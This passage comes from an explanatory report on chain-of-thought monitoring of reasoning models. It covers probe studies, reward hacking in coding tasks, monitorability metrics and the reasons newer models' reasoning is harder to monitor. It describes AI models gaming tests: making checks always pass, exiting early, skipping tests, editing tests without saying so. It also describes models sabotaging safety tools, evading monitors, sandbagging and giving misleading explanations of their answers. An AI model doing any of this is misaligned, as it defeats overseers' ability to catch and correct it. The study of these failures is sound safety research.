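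For *Reasoning Theater* (2026), Boppana, Ma and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict the final answer of the May 2025 version of R1 from the model's internal activations. They compared the probe with a language model that could read only R1's text. On MMLU, the easier benchmark, the probe could often predict R1's answer near the start, long before the text revealed it. On GPQA Diamond, the harder one, the predictions from the activations and from the text improved together. The average difference between their rates of improvement was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. R1 had apparently reached its answer to many of the easy questions early and kept writing as if it hadn't, whereas on hard questions the text changed along with the activations.

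Kambhampati and colleagues had called it unwarranted to read an "aha" as a sudden change inside the model. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and "aha" moments occurred almost only in responses where the probe also showed a large shift in the predicted answer, which suggests that such phrases have some connection to what happens inside the model. However, their results were inconsistent on whether the phrase and the shift came at the same point, so an "aha" is better evidence that R1 found a question difficult than that R1 had an insight at that moment.

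Written reasoning can also affect a model's answer when there is nothing to calculate. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked R1 for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They planted a sentence in its reasoning telling it to leave out Einstein because it hated humans. Across 50 such questions, the share of lists that included the expected name fell from 99.7% to 26.4%. When asked why it had left the name out, R1 gave the planted reason only 5.1% of the time. It usually gave a more respectable reason, such as wanting a variety of fields. A model's later explanation of its answer can therefore be much less reliable than the reasoning it wrote before answering.

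These experiments are evidence against the strongest sceptical reading, because changing the content of the text often changes the answer. They support the sceptics on easy questions and on much of what a model writes after it has settled on an answer. None of them shows that the text includes all of the model's reasoning, even on hard tasks. As Korbak and colleagues acknowledge, the written reasoning could contain the harmless part while the incriminating part stays in the activations, and fewer tasks will require written steps as models learn to do more without them.

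## Can misbehaviour be caught by reading the reasoning?

RL reinforces whatever passes the check. A program that runs tests on a model's code checks whether the tests pass, but not whether the code does its job. A model can therefore earn reward for code that passes the tests without doing its job, which is a form of reward hacking. DeepSeek often saw agents attempt reward hacking while it trained V4.1-Flash. People also exploit rewards in this way. In 1902 the government in Hanoi paid residents for every rat tail they handed in, and some began to farm rats.

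Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) use the Hanoi story in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* to introduce a problem at OpenAI. As the company scaled up RL, its agents found hacks more complex and harder to detect. Until then, the only general remedy was for people to inspect the agents' behaviour by hand. With reasoning models, a second model could also check the first one's chain of thought for signs of cheating.

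Such a monitor doesn't need a complete account of the model's reasoning. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, give the example of a model that leaves out "2 × 2 = 4" when writing out a long multiplication. Its text isn't fully faithful, but a monitor that can fill in the missing step can still follow it. OpenAI therefore cares mainly about monitorability, the degree to which an observer can predict a property of a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheats, from what the observer can see. A model that doesn't mention a hint in a multiple-choice test may still write down a plan to cheat.

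### A plan to "fudge" the tests

One of OpenAI's models did this during training. It had to repair a small code repository, and it noted in its chain of thought that the tests checked only one function. It wrote that a genuine solution would be hard, but that it could "fudge" the result by making the checking function always return "true". GPT-4o, an older and weaker model that OpenAI had prompted to look for such tricks, flagged the attempt.

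The model under observation was OpenAI's most advanced at the time. During the same training run it discovered two hacks that worked in nearly every coding task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the testing software skip them. Both left a recognisable string in the code, so Baker and colleagues could count them afterwards and compare two versions of the GPT-4o monitor. One saw only the agent's actions and outputs, while the other also saw its reasoning:

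| | Actions and outputs only | With the chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Early exits caught (%) | 40 | 93 |
| Skipped tests caught (%) | 80 | 97 |
| Both hacks together (%) | 60 | 95 |
| Flags that were one of these two hacks (%) | 81 | 77 |

Reading the reasoning cut the share of missed hacks from 40% to 5%. The last row understates both monitors' accuracy, because they looked for any kind of cheating, and a correct flag for a third kind counts as an error here.

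However, these hacks were easy to catch because they were so common. OpenAI's researchers noticed the first one themselves at about the same time as the monitor flagged it. The monitor also flagged rarer tricks, such as writing placeholder code where the tests were weak or copying expected answers from the test files, but nobody knows how many of those it missed. The researchers had come across few of them and had not yet searched systematically.

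### Penalising bad thoughts

If a monitor can spot cheating so well, an obvious next step is to make its judgement part of the reward. Baker and colleagues tried this with a less advanced model on the same kind of coding tasks. They deliberately left the tests editable, told the model not to edit them, and counted a solution as cheating if it passed only because the model had changed them.

When the reward did not include the monitor, the model soon learned to edit the tests, which was easier than solving the problem. Its chain of thought described this openly, and halfway through training, a GPT-4o monitor that read only the chain of thought caught almost every case.

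The researchers then trained another copy that earned its reward only if the tests passed and the monitor flagged no cheating. This copy wrote more genuine solutions and cheated less than the first, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor now caught almost none of it. In one typical example, the model considered a few sensible fixes, wrote that it wanted to double-check some files, and then changed a test to make it pass.

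The arithmetic of GRPO, the algorithm used to train R1, shows how this can happen. Suppose that all 16 attempts at a problem pass the tests. Four solve the problem honestly, eight cheat and admit it in the reasoning, and four cheat without mentioning it. If the monitor catches only the open cheats, those eight get a reward of 0 and the other eight get 1. GRPO then gives each open cheat an advantage of −1 and each of the others +1, so training reinforces a silent cheat as strongly as an honest solution. Which of the two becomes more common depends on which is easier for the model to learn.

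Early in training the penalty was an improvement, since it produced a more capable model that cheated no more than before. Baker and colleagues could see when the silent cheating began because they had built tasks in which a program could detect it. Ordinary training has no such program, so a developer who hoped to stop before that point could not rely on the alarms. They would become less frequent whether the model had become honest or had only stopped writing about its cheating.

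They therefore recommended leaving the chain of thought alone and accepting some drawbacks, such as a slightly less capable model. The experiment doesn't show that models can hide every kind of cheating by leaving it out of their reasoning. Editing a test takes little thought, so the model could do it without planning in writing, and the monitor in this experiment couldn't see the edit itself. A more elaborate hack would be harder to carry out without writing anything about it.

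### From cheating on tests to sabotage

Anthropic found in November 2025 that a model that learns to cheat on coding tasks can start to misbehave in other ways. Its researchers took a pretrained model, supplied it with hints on ways to cheat the reward, and trained it on coding tasks that Anthropic had already used to develop Claude, as The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the model learned to hack these environments and also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so.

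Strictly forbidding the hacks made sabotage and lying more likely, possibly because a model rewarded for breaking an explicit rule learns to break rules more generally. Because the researchers had supplied the hints, the experiment is evidence of what happens once a model hacks its rewards, but little evidence of how often a model would start by itself.

In a 2026 follow-up, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Anthropic researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 environments they knew to be hackable. In simulated tests, it carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade monitoring. It behaved well when nothing was obviously grading it, so such tests alone would have missed this misbehaviour. This is a good reason to also monitor what models do and write in actual use. After real cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic similarly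 conceded in *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment that severe.

### A joint appeal from rival laboratories

In July 2025 Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and several other organisations published a position paper asking developers to preserve the ability to monitor models' chains of thought. Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever endorsed it. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect a chain of thought to reveal misbehaviour.

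Monitoring can work because a model has to reason in writing (necessity) or because it tends to even when it doesn't have to (propensity). The most severe harms, such as a model secretly copying its own parameters to another computer, probably require long planning, which a transformer has to do at least partly in writing. Propensity is less dependable because training could remove it. The model that edited its tests without mentioning it in its reasoning had lost this propensity on a task that didn't require written reasoning. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of monitoring's success so far came from each.

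They list several developments that could make the text less useful:

| Development | How it could hide the reasoning |
|---|---|
| Much more RL | Rewards for right answers don't require readable English, so the text may drift away from it |
| Direct training of the reasoning | Rewards for short, polite or harmless reasoning change what the model writes, perhaps without changing what it does |
| Indirect pressure | The same parameters write the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer to look good can affect both |
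| New architectures | A model that can reason at length in its internal activations may not need to write anything down |

R1 had already received some direct training on its reasoning, because its harmlessness reward scored the reasoning as well as the answer. OpenAI uses the monitor to find and repair faulty training tasks, which may create indirect pressure too. If a model exploits a flaw without mentioning it in its reasoning, the flaw is likely to go unrepaired and the model continues to be rewarded for exploiting it.

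Korbak and colleagues ask developers to build tests of monitorability, publish the results with each model and take them into account when deciding what to train and release. If monitorability falls during a training run, for instance, a developer could release an earlier version of the model. The researchers also think a developer might reasonably train the chain of thought directly if doing so made a model much safer and only slightly harder to monitor.

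They make no recommendation on whether companies should show raw reasoning to users. If companies did, users could report problems, but the companies would face the pressure that led OpenAI to hide o1's raw reasoning. In *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, decided against recommending disclosure so that developers would feel no pressure to "sanitize" the text. This safety argument is reasonable, but it also suits companies with a commercial interest in hiding their models' reasoning. The brief calls monitoring a useful layer of defence but "not a silver bullet", because it works best against harms that a model can't cause without complex reasoning.

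### How OpenAI measures monitorability

In December 2025 OpenAI published *Monitoring Monitorability*, a set of 13 evaluations in 24 environments. The evaluations are of three types. Intervention tests extend the hint test, and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning why the model's behaviour changed. Process tests use problems that can be solved in only a few ways, which experts have listed, and check whether the monitor can identify the one the model used. Outcome-property tests check whether the monitor can predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether the model cheated in its code.

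The score is called g-mean², the square of a geometric mean:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of runs with misbehaviour that the monitor flags. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of runs without misbehaviour that it does not flag.

Suppose a model cheats in 10 of 1,000 runs, and a monitor's score is its true positive rate (TPR) multiplied by its true negative rate (TNR). A monitor that never flags a run is right 99% of the time but scores 0, because its TPR is 0. One that flags every run also scores 0, because its TNR is 0. One that flags runs at random scores at most 0.25 on average. A monitor that catches 9 of the 10 cheats and wrongly flags 99 of the 990 honest runs scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

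That is a good score, but only 9 of this monitor's 108 alarms are real. Whether it is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. False alarms do little harm if the system can discard the response and generate another, but they waste a lot of work if a person has to investigate each one.

OpenAI found most leading reasoning models "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". In almost every setting, a monitor did substantially better with the chain of thought than with actions and outputs alone. A notable failure was a test of sycophancy, in which models shifted their ethical judgements to please the user but rarely left evidence of this in the text.

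Longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, so OpenAI also tried to get more of it after the model had finished responding. It asked the model a follow-up question, such as "Did you do something sketchy?", and let the monitor read the reasoning the model wrote before replying. This improved the monitor's predictions. The reply itself helped less, since models revealed less in it than in the reasoning.

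The researchers also tracked monitorability during two of OpenAI's largest RL runs. It rose at first and then changed little, so RL at that scale did not materially harm it. But this evidence comes from only two runs, and OpenAI warned that much larger ones might turn out differently. Some models released in 2026 have been harder to monitor.

One test had seemed to show harm. It measured sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly, and its score fell late in one of the runs. Guan and colleagues later traced this to noise. For each problem, they sampled the model 30 times with an incentive to fail and 30 times without one, and estimated the effect of the incentive as

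TE = p₁ − p₀

where p₁ and p₀ are the rates of wrong answers with and without it. They kept every problem with a positive estimate. But if the incentive has no effect at all, about half the estimates come out positive by chance, and the monitor then loses points for missing sandbagging that never happened. The corrected method uses 60% of the samples to decide whether the effect on a problem is real and the rest to compute the score. From about step 600 too few problems qualified for a score. The correction removes the evidence of harm, but it leaves no measurement for those later steps, so it can't show that sandbagging would still have been visible in the text.

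### The "monitorability tax"

A larger model applies more computation to every token, so it can do more of its reasoning before it writes anything. OpenAI tested whether this makes larger models harder to monitor. It trained a family of models whose pretraining computation varied a hundredfold, gave them all the same kind of RL, and ran each at many levels of reasoning effort.

A developer could generally run a smaller model at higher effort instead of a large model at low effort. The smaller model would write more, perform nearly as well and be much easier to monitor. It would also use more computation for each answer and might be slightly less capable, drawbacks that OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. Baker and colleagues had used the same term for what a developer gives up by leaving the chain of thought untrained.

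OpenAI trained each model only once, and one of the middle-sized models didn't fit the trend, so the size of the tax is uncertain. The capability tests covered mathematics, science and code, the same subjects as the RL training, and a small model may fall further behind a larger one on unfamiliar work. A company that accepts the tax also has slower products than a competitor that doesn't.

### Grading the reasoning by accident

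By 2026 the main American laboratories broadly agreed that they shouldn't reward or punish what a model writes in its chain of thought, but this rule proved difficult to follow. OpenAI built a system to search its past training runs for violations and found that some of its graders, the language models that score responses during RL, had been able to read the reasoning. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking, where such a grader had scored 1.5% of the responses in the affected part of training.

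OpenAI concluded that the mistake had probably done no substantial damage. Its main evidence was that access to the reasoning had no measurable effect on the graders' scores, and that the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant through the affected training. For the smaller GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also repeated the training without the error and got the same monitorability score. It showed a draft of its analysis to Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, which published its assessment as *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

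Redwood Research's reviewer mostly agreed, writing that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about rare statements. If the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected responses, and the grader marked it down only there, the penalty would apply to 1.5% × 0.1% of responses, or 15 per million (the reviewer mistakenly gives a figure ten times as high). Neither of OpenAI's checks would detect so small an effect, but over a long enough training run the model could learn to stop mentioning the subject.

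This matters because modern RL runs are so large. The reviewer estimates that OpenAI's comparison couldn't rule out the reasoning changing the grader's verdict 1% of the time. If the whole run came to ten trillion tokens, which is a guess, as many as 1.5 billion could have been affected. That may be more training than in almost any published experiment on how fast monitorability breaks down. OpenAI ran its own experiments, nearly all with more affected samples than any of its released models, and the properties it measured in the reasoning didn't change substantially. Other properties might change faster, including how often a model admits to a bad motive.

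The reviewer put the chance that the error had suppressed such admissions at perhaps 3%. If it had, a monitor would probably still catch the model planning a harmful act, but researchers would have lost an early sign that something was wrong with the model's goals. Later models trained on its outputs might also inherit the problem. The reviewer had to take some of OpenAI's statements on trust, because OpenAI didn't share the evidence for them or say how much RL was involved.

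*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that during Claude Mythos's training, a technical error exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier, smaller error of the same kind had affected Opus 4.6 too.

### What ordinary training does to the text

Models may learn to obscure their reasoning even if graders see only the answer. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) identifies two ways this can happen. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may carry that style over into its reasoning. Safe-looking reasoning also makes a safe-looking answer more likely, because each token depends on the ones before it, so RL reinforces both together. Other experiments have also found that models can learn to obscure their reasoning when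 nobody penalises it.

RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the method behind R1-Zero, looks more benign. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained two small reasoning models, one of them distilled from R1, for 800 steps on different kinds of task. They rewarded only accuracy and format, and measured g-mean² mostly with hint tests. These are the average changes for the two models:

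| Training tasks | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All types | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the gain came early, as in OpenAI's large runs and in Anthropic's hint experiments with Claude. The early column reports the best result from several checkpoints, so its figures are somewhat inflated. The choice of tasks clearly mattered, and more capable models weren't reliably more monitorable. Adding a final stage of instruction-following, after training on everything else, raised the larger model's best score from 0.54 to 0.64 and the smaller model's from 0.42 to 0.57.

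Xiong and colleagues also looked for the cause, and found that the models' responses had become less varied and that the models paid more attention to the prompt while reasoning. They found little sign that the models' answers depended more heavily on the reasoning. A model that attends closely to its prompt will presumably mention a hint it finds there, which raises its score on hint tests. But this may not help a monitor catch an agent that thinks of its own way to cheat.

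Xiong and colleagues found that allowing longer responses during training tended to reduce the gain in monitorability, even when it improved performance. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding about longer reasoning, because OpenAI varied how long models reasoned after training.

### Training a model to write informative reasoning

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) proposes training models to be monitorable, whereas the work above is about preserving the monitorability they already have. Its method rewards reasoning that makes the model's own output predictable. It uses no monitor or labels, because rewarding a model when a monitor judges it correctly has produced only limited and inconsistent gains in earlier work, and because developers can't label kinds of misbehaviour they haven't thought of.

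For a prompt x, the model writes n chains of thought, z₁, …, zₙ, each followed by an output oᵢ. The reward for attempt i is

rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) × [ log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log( (1/n) Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ) ) ]

where |oᵢ| is the length of the output in tokens. The first term measures how probable the output is after its own chain of thought, and the second how probable it is on average after all the chains for that prompt. Suppose there are four attempts, and one output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after each of the others. The average is 0.275, and the part in square brackets is log(0.8/0.275), or about 1.07. If the reasoning is so bland that it could lead equally well to a real solution or a cheat, all four probabilities are the same and the reward is zero. Averaged over many attempts, the part in brackets estimates the mutual information between reasoning and output, meaning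 how much the one tells an observer about the other.

Two additions make the method safer. Training caps the reward for chains of thought that are already informative, so that it concentrates on the least informative ones. It also penalises the model for changing which outputs follow from a given chain of thought. Without this penalty, the model could earn the reward by using a private code in which some harmless phrase means "I will cheat".

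An earlier paper from the same group, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), had added such a reward to ordinary RL to stop a model from learning to fool a monitor. Anwar and colleagues instead use it as a separate stage afterwards, to repair models whose reasoning has already become uninformative. One was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had trained to cheat on programming tests without revealing it:

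| | Before repair (%) | Reward alone (%) | Reward with the penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions that cheat | 86.3 | 10.7 | 26.6 |
| Solutions that are correct | 11.2 | 20.7 | 48.6 |
| Cheats the monitor catches | 1.4 | 54.5 | 37.4 |
| Other solutions wrongly flagged | 2.9 | 20.1 | 3.9 |

Anwar and colleagues prefer the version with the penalty because it raises few false alarms and solves far more problems. Its g-mean² is slightly lower, at about 0.36 against 0.44, and its monitor still misses more than 60% of the remaining cheats. The larger benefit is that the model cheats much less, mostly because it shifted towards reasoning that already led to correct code, and less because it became open about its cheating.

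In another experiment, a customer-support model had learned to deny product defects. After the repair with the penalty, its denials fell from 55.6% to 24.5% of the relevant conversations, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining denials, up from 39.5% before the repair. The third repair was on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, whose reasoning had become less informative after training to keep it short. The method recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on graduate-level science questions while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. It recovered only 24% on the AIME, so the phrase "most or all" in the paper's summary overstates the recovery.

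The method also helped undamaged models. After the training, a small model distilled from R1 gave unsafe responses to 19.0% of one set of harmful requests, down from 25.7%. A monitor reading the model's unfinished reasoning also became better at predicting which responses would be unsafe.

The training puts direct pressure on the chain of thought, which Baker and colleagues advised against, but it does not use a particular monitor that the model could learn to fool. The researchers deliberately created the failures they repaired. They have not yet tested the method on failures that arise on their own in stronger agents, or checked whether the gains last through another round of ordinary RL.

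## Why is the reasoning of newer models harder to monitor?

In 2025 OpenAI found that two of its largest RL runs had done little harm to monitorability. But when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra included less incriminating information in its chain of thought and could sometimes get past the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage.

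The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government, has seen a similar change across several developers' models. In May 2026 Taylor, an AISI researcher, said that in their personal view oversight was "pretty decent", because people could usually catch a model that deliberately did something bad. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) had reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

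Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and they have more control over the reasoning they do write. Some also have architectures that allow more computation between tokens.

### Solving problems without writing

A monitor can read only the reasoning a model writes down, and a model needs to write down its reasoning only when a task is too hard to do in its internal activations. How hard a task a model can do without written reasoning is called its no-CoT (no chain-of-thought) capability.

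AISI measures how well a model can solve competition mathematics problems without writing out any working. The model's time horizon is the time a strong student would need for problems that the model solves half the time. AISI's December estimate for Astra was about 40 minutes, while no model it had tested before exceeded about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site.

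In September, after a short round of testing, AISI had estimated 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. It warned that Astra's figure might be too high because its training data might have included some of the problems (contamination). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes both the figures and the warning. The warning presumably applies to the December estimate too.

An outside group got a similar answer with a wider set of tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) describes 37 benchmarks on which Astra had to answer at once. These are some of its scores, with those of an earlier OpenAI model:

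| Task, with no written reasoning | GPT-5.5 (%) | GPT-6 Astra (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 64 | 89 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles | 1 | 55 |
| Questions about cause and effect | 44 | 100 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |

R1 needed its full chain of thought to score 71.5% on GPQA Diamond. Newer models can do more reasoning without writing it out, but the gains are uneven, and Astra still fails most sudoku puzzles when it can't write out its steps.

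Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks, so too few tasks were hard enough to show the limit of its ability. The first estimate of its time horizon was an implausible 150 minutes. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that would take a person between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This brought the estimate down to about 19 minutes. They think the true figure is probably between 15 and 40 minutes, compared with about 3 for GPT-5.5. That agrees with AISI's estimate, but it is only a rough check because it depends so much on the imaginary benchmarks.

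A horizon of 19 minutes also sounds more definite than it is. The researchers fitted a curve of the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ˢ)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and s measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With h at 18.7 minutes and s at about 0.55, Astra would solve 80% of tasks that take a person a minute and a half, and about a third of tasks that take an hour. So it is unreliable well below its horizon and sometimes succeeds far above it.

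A model that can do several minutes' worth of mathematics without writing out its reasoning can't necessarily do the same amount of scheming. Readers of the post disagreed about how much time scheming would take. One thought that even four minutes of unwritten thought would be enough for a person to consider escaping and look for a harmless-looking first step. Another thought that an hour was still too short for serious long-term planning, provided AI companies were moderately competent.

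Astra can also benefit from text unrelated to the problem. Its accuracy in competition mathematics rose by about 12 points when the researchers added 500 counting tokens to the prompt. Wei and colleagues had found that a row of dots barely helped a 2022 model.

### Why better prediction reduces the need to write

Pretraining, which produces the base model, may be the main source of this ability. It reduces the model's loss, which is the logarithm of its perplexity. Both fall as the model gets better at predicting the next token.

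Suppose the training text contains "47 × 83 = 3901". The writer worked out the product elsewhere, but the model has to predict it straight after the equals sign, without writing any working. If we treat the number as one token, the loss is 2.30 (−log 0.1) when the model gives it a probability of 10%, and 0.11 when the model gives it 90%. Training therefore pushes the model to do the multiplication in a single pass. The same happens when a proof skips a step or a programmer writes the right line of code without a comment. A model can also lower its loss by learning more facts or a writer's habits, but lower loss generally requires more useful computation per token.

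The evidence fits this explanation. An OpenAI study from November 2026, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al.), found that lower perplexity in the base model improves reasoning without a chain of thought. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that the two are strongly correlated.

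This is awkward for developers because they want pretraining to lower loss. They can choose not to grade a model's chain of thought, but they can't easily make a base model better at predicting text while keeping it just as dependent on writing out its reasoning. METR calculates that OpenAI's loss has also been falling much faster since early 2026.

### Controlling what the reasoning contains

Chain-of-thought (CoT) controllability is how well a model can follow instructions about the content or form of its reasoning. A model that can't follow such instructions would probably struggle to hide a plan from someone monitoring its reasoning.

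In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* introduced a test of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs a question from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid a certain word. A model's score is the share of its chains of thought that follow the instruction.

Thirteen reasoning models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They understood the instruction, since they often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking it but kept breaking it. Telling them that someone was monitoring them raised the scores only slightly. Larger models scored somewhat higher, but scores fell as models reasoned for longer. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to pose a major risk at the time, though it didn't know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low.

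They rose within six months. OpenAI's September system card compares three models on chains of thought of between 750 and 1,250 tokens:

| Model | Chains that followed the instruction (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9 |

Short reasoning is easier to control, and Astra writes in a more compressed style than its predecessors. Unless the chains compared are of similar length, some of its apparent gain could come from writing less. In AISI's own test, Astra complied 93% of the time and Sol 48%.

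Long reasoning still offers some protection. If Astra complies with an instruction over 1,000 tokens 60.9% of the time and slips at a constant rate, it would comply about 23% of the time over 3,000 tokens (0.609³) and about 0.7% of the time over 10,000 tokens (0.609¹⁰). Real slips won't be this regular, but AISI also found that models have trouble keeping to such an instruction over tens of thousands of words.

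These tests measure what a model can do when told to. Avoiding a word on request is very different from concealing a harmful plan unprompted. AISI gives no figures on how often models do anything similar in ordinary use.

### Does RL make the problem worse?

The studies seem to contradict each other. *Monitoring Monitorability* found little change over two large RL runs, and Xiong and colleagues found that RL with verifiable rewards often improved monitorability. OpenAI's March study even found that RL reduced controllability. The controllability score of OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, fell by more than 90% during training on mathematics. But in November Pachocki and colleagues reported that RL can increase controllability, as can training on data generated by other models.

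Part of the conflict disappears if we distinguish what a model does by default from what it can do when asked. The 2025 evaluations mostly tested whether a model left evidence in its reasoning when nobody had asked it to hide that evidence. RL could leave this default behavior unchanged while giving the model more control over what it writes.

The content of the RL probably matters too. OLMo's training rewarded correct answers in mathematics but not following instructions about style, so that skill may have faded. Commercial models train on a much wider range of tasks, many of which require them to obey detailed instructions, and they might learn to do the same in their chain of thought. Xiong and colleagues got their largest gains in monitorability from instruction-following tasks, but the same tasks might also teach models to control their chain of thought. This is a guess, since nobody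 seems to have measured both effects in one training run.

It also can't fully explain why Astra's reasoning became less revealing, because that happened in OpenAI's standard tests too, where nobody told the model to hide anything. A more likely explanation for those results is higher no-CoT capability, meaning that Astra can do more without writing out its reasoning and so leaves less evidence of it.

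### Recurrent depth and latent reasoning

In an ordinary transformer, information passes through each layer once before the model chooses a token. With recurrent depth, the model runs some of its layers several times. If a first layers and c last layers run once, and a block of b layers between them runs R times, the number of sequential steps before each token is

D = a + R·b + c

A model might have 10 layers at the start, 40 in the middle and 10 at the end, so an ordinary pass has 60 steps. Running the middle block four times raises this to 10 + 160 + 10 = 180 steps without adding parameters. People also call such a model a looped transformer.

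Li and colleagues found a limit on how many operations a transformer can do in sequence without writing. Looping raises that limit, so a task that used to require a written step may no longer need one. But the model still has to choose a token after a fixed number of loops, so any longer series of dependent steps must pass through the text.

Fully latent reasoning would remove that restriction. The model would feed its internal vector into the next step instead of choosing a token, and could do this for any number of steps. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 passes on at most about 17 bits of information (log₂ 100,000). An internal vector consists of thousands of numbers and can hold far more, which is why the idea attracts developers. But this reasoning would leave no text for a monitor to read, and the argument by Korbak and colleagues that models must write down long chains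 of reasoning would no longer apply.

Astra, by contrast, writes its chain of thought in ordinary language. AISI could generally understand it but found more phrases with unclear meaning than in earlier models. AISI also had preliminary evidence that the text may become harder to read in the later turns of a long task.

### The dispute over Astra

The news site The Information reported in September that Astra uses recurrent depth, and some people concluded that OpenAI had given up readable reasoning for performance. OpenAI replied that Astra uses only a small amount of recurrent depth and that this had only a slight effect on monitorability. Tomek Korbak, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the company attributed the decline in monitorability to a jump in intelligence, not to architecture or direct pressure on the chain of thought.

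The link between perplexity and how well models solve problems without a chain of thought supports OpenAI's explanation. If better base models generally need to write out less of their reasoning, then a much better base model should be harder to monitor even if its developer makes no mistakes. This explanation would also have the worst consequences for everyone else, since other companies' models would become harder to monitor as they improve.

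Critics doubt it mainly because the jump was so large. The outside estimate came from a group that had used data up to April 2026 to forecast no-CoT time horizons. Its median forecast was that they could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra appears to have done this in September 2026. The jump needs an explanation, but it doesn't show that OpenAI changed anything else, since a forecast can fail because progress sped up.

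Architecture could be part of that explanation. draganover argues that architectural changes can raise no-CoT capability (what a model can do without writing out its reasoning) beyond what perplexity alone would predict, and OpenAI's own November study also reports that some of these changes raise it. The effect of architecture is hard to separate from that of a better base model because recurrent depth (looping through layers) may also lower perplexity. A developer that credits the gain to a better base model could therefore be including part of the architecture's effect. The cleanest test, which OpenAI could run but outsiders can't, would be to train two models to the same loss, one with loops and one without, and compare their no-CoT capability.

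Intelligence also poorly explains why controllability differs between companies' models. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its reasoning than any current model, although it came out before the test existed and newer models surpass it in other ways. Even weaker Gemini models do better on this measure than OpenAI's, so something in how developers train their models must matter.

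One possible cause is unintended training pressure on the chain of thought. Cheng quotes an experiment from the safety documentation for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which analysed a small training run where the reward could depend on the chain of thought. The share of reward hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, that share stayed about the same. This is good evidence that such pressure can make reasoning harder to monitor, but it doesn't show that Astra's training involved any. OpenAI had accidentally graded the reasoning of some earlier models, but says that GPT-5.5 was not among them and that it still aims to avoid the practice.

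Training data is harder to rule out as a cause. The internet now contains a lot of text about how AI companies read their models' reasoning, and new models learn from it. OpenAI found in November that model-generated data can raise controllability, so training data plausibly had some effect, but the finding doesn't show how large the effect was in Astra.

On this evidence, OpenAI is probably right that much of the rise in no-CoT capability comes from better base models. This explanation is weaker for the rise in controllability, because OpenAI's own study traces that rise to RL and model-generated data, which developers choose to use.

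### What monitors still catch

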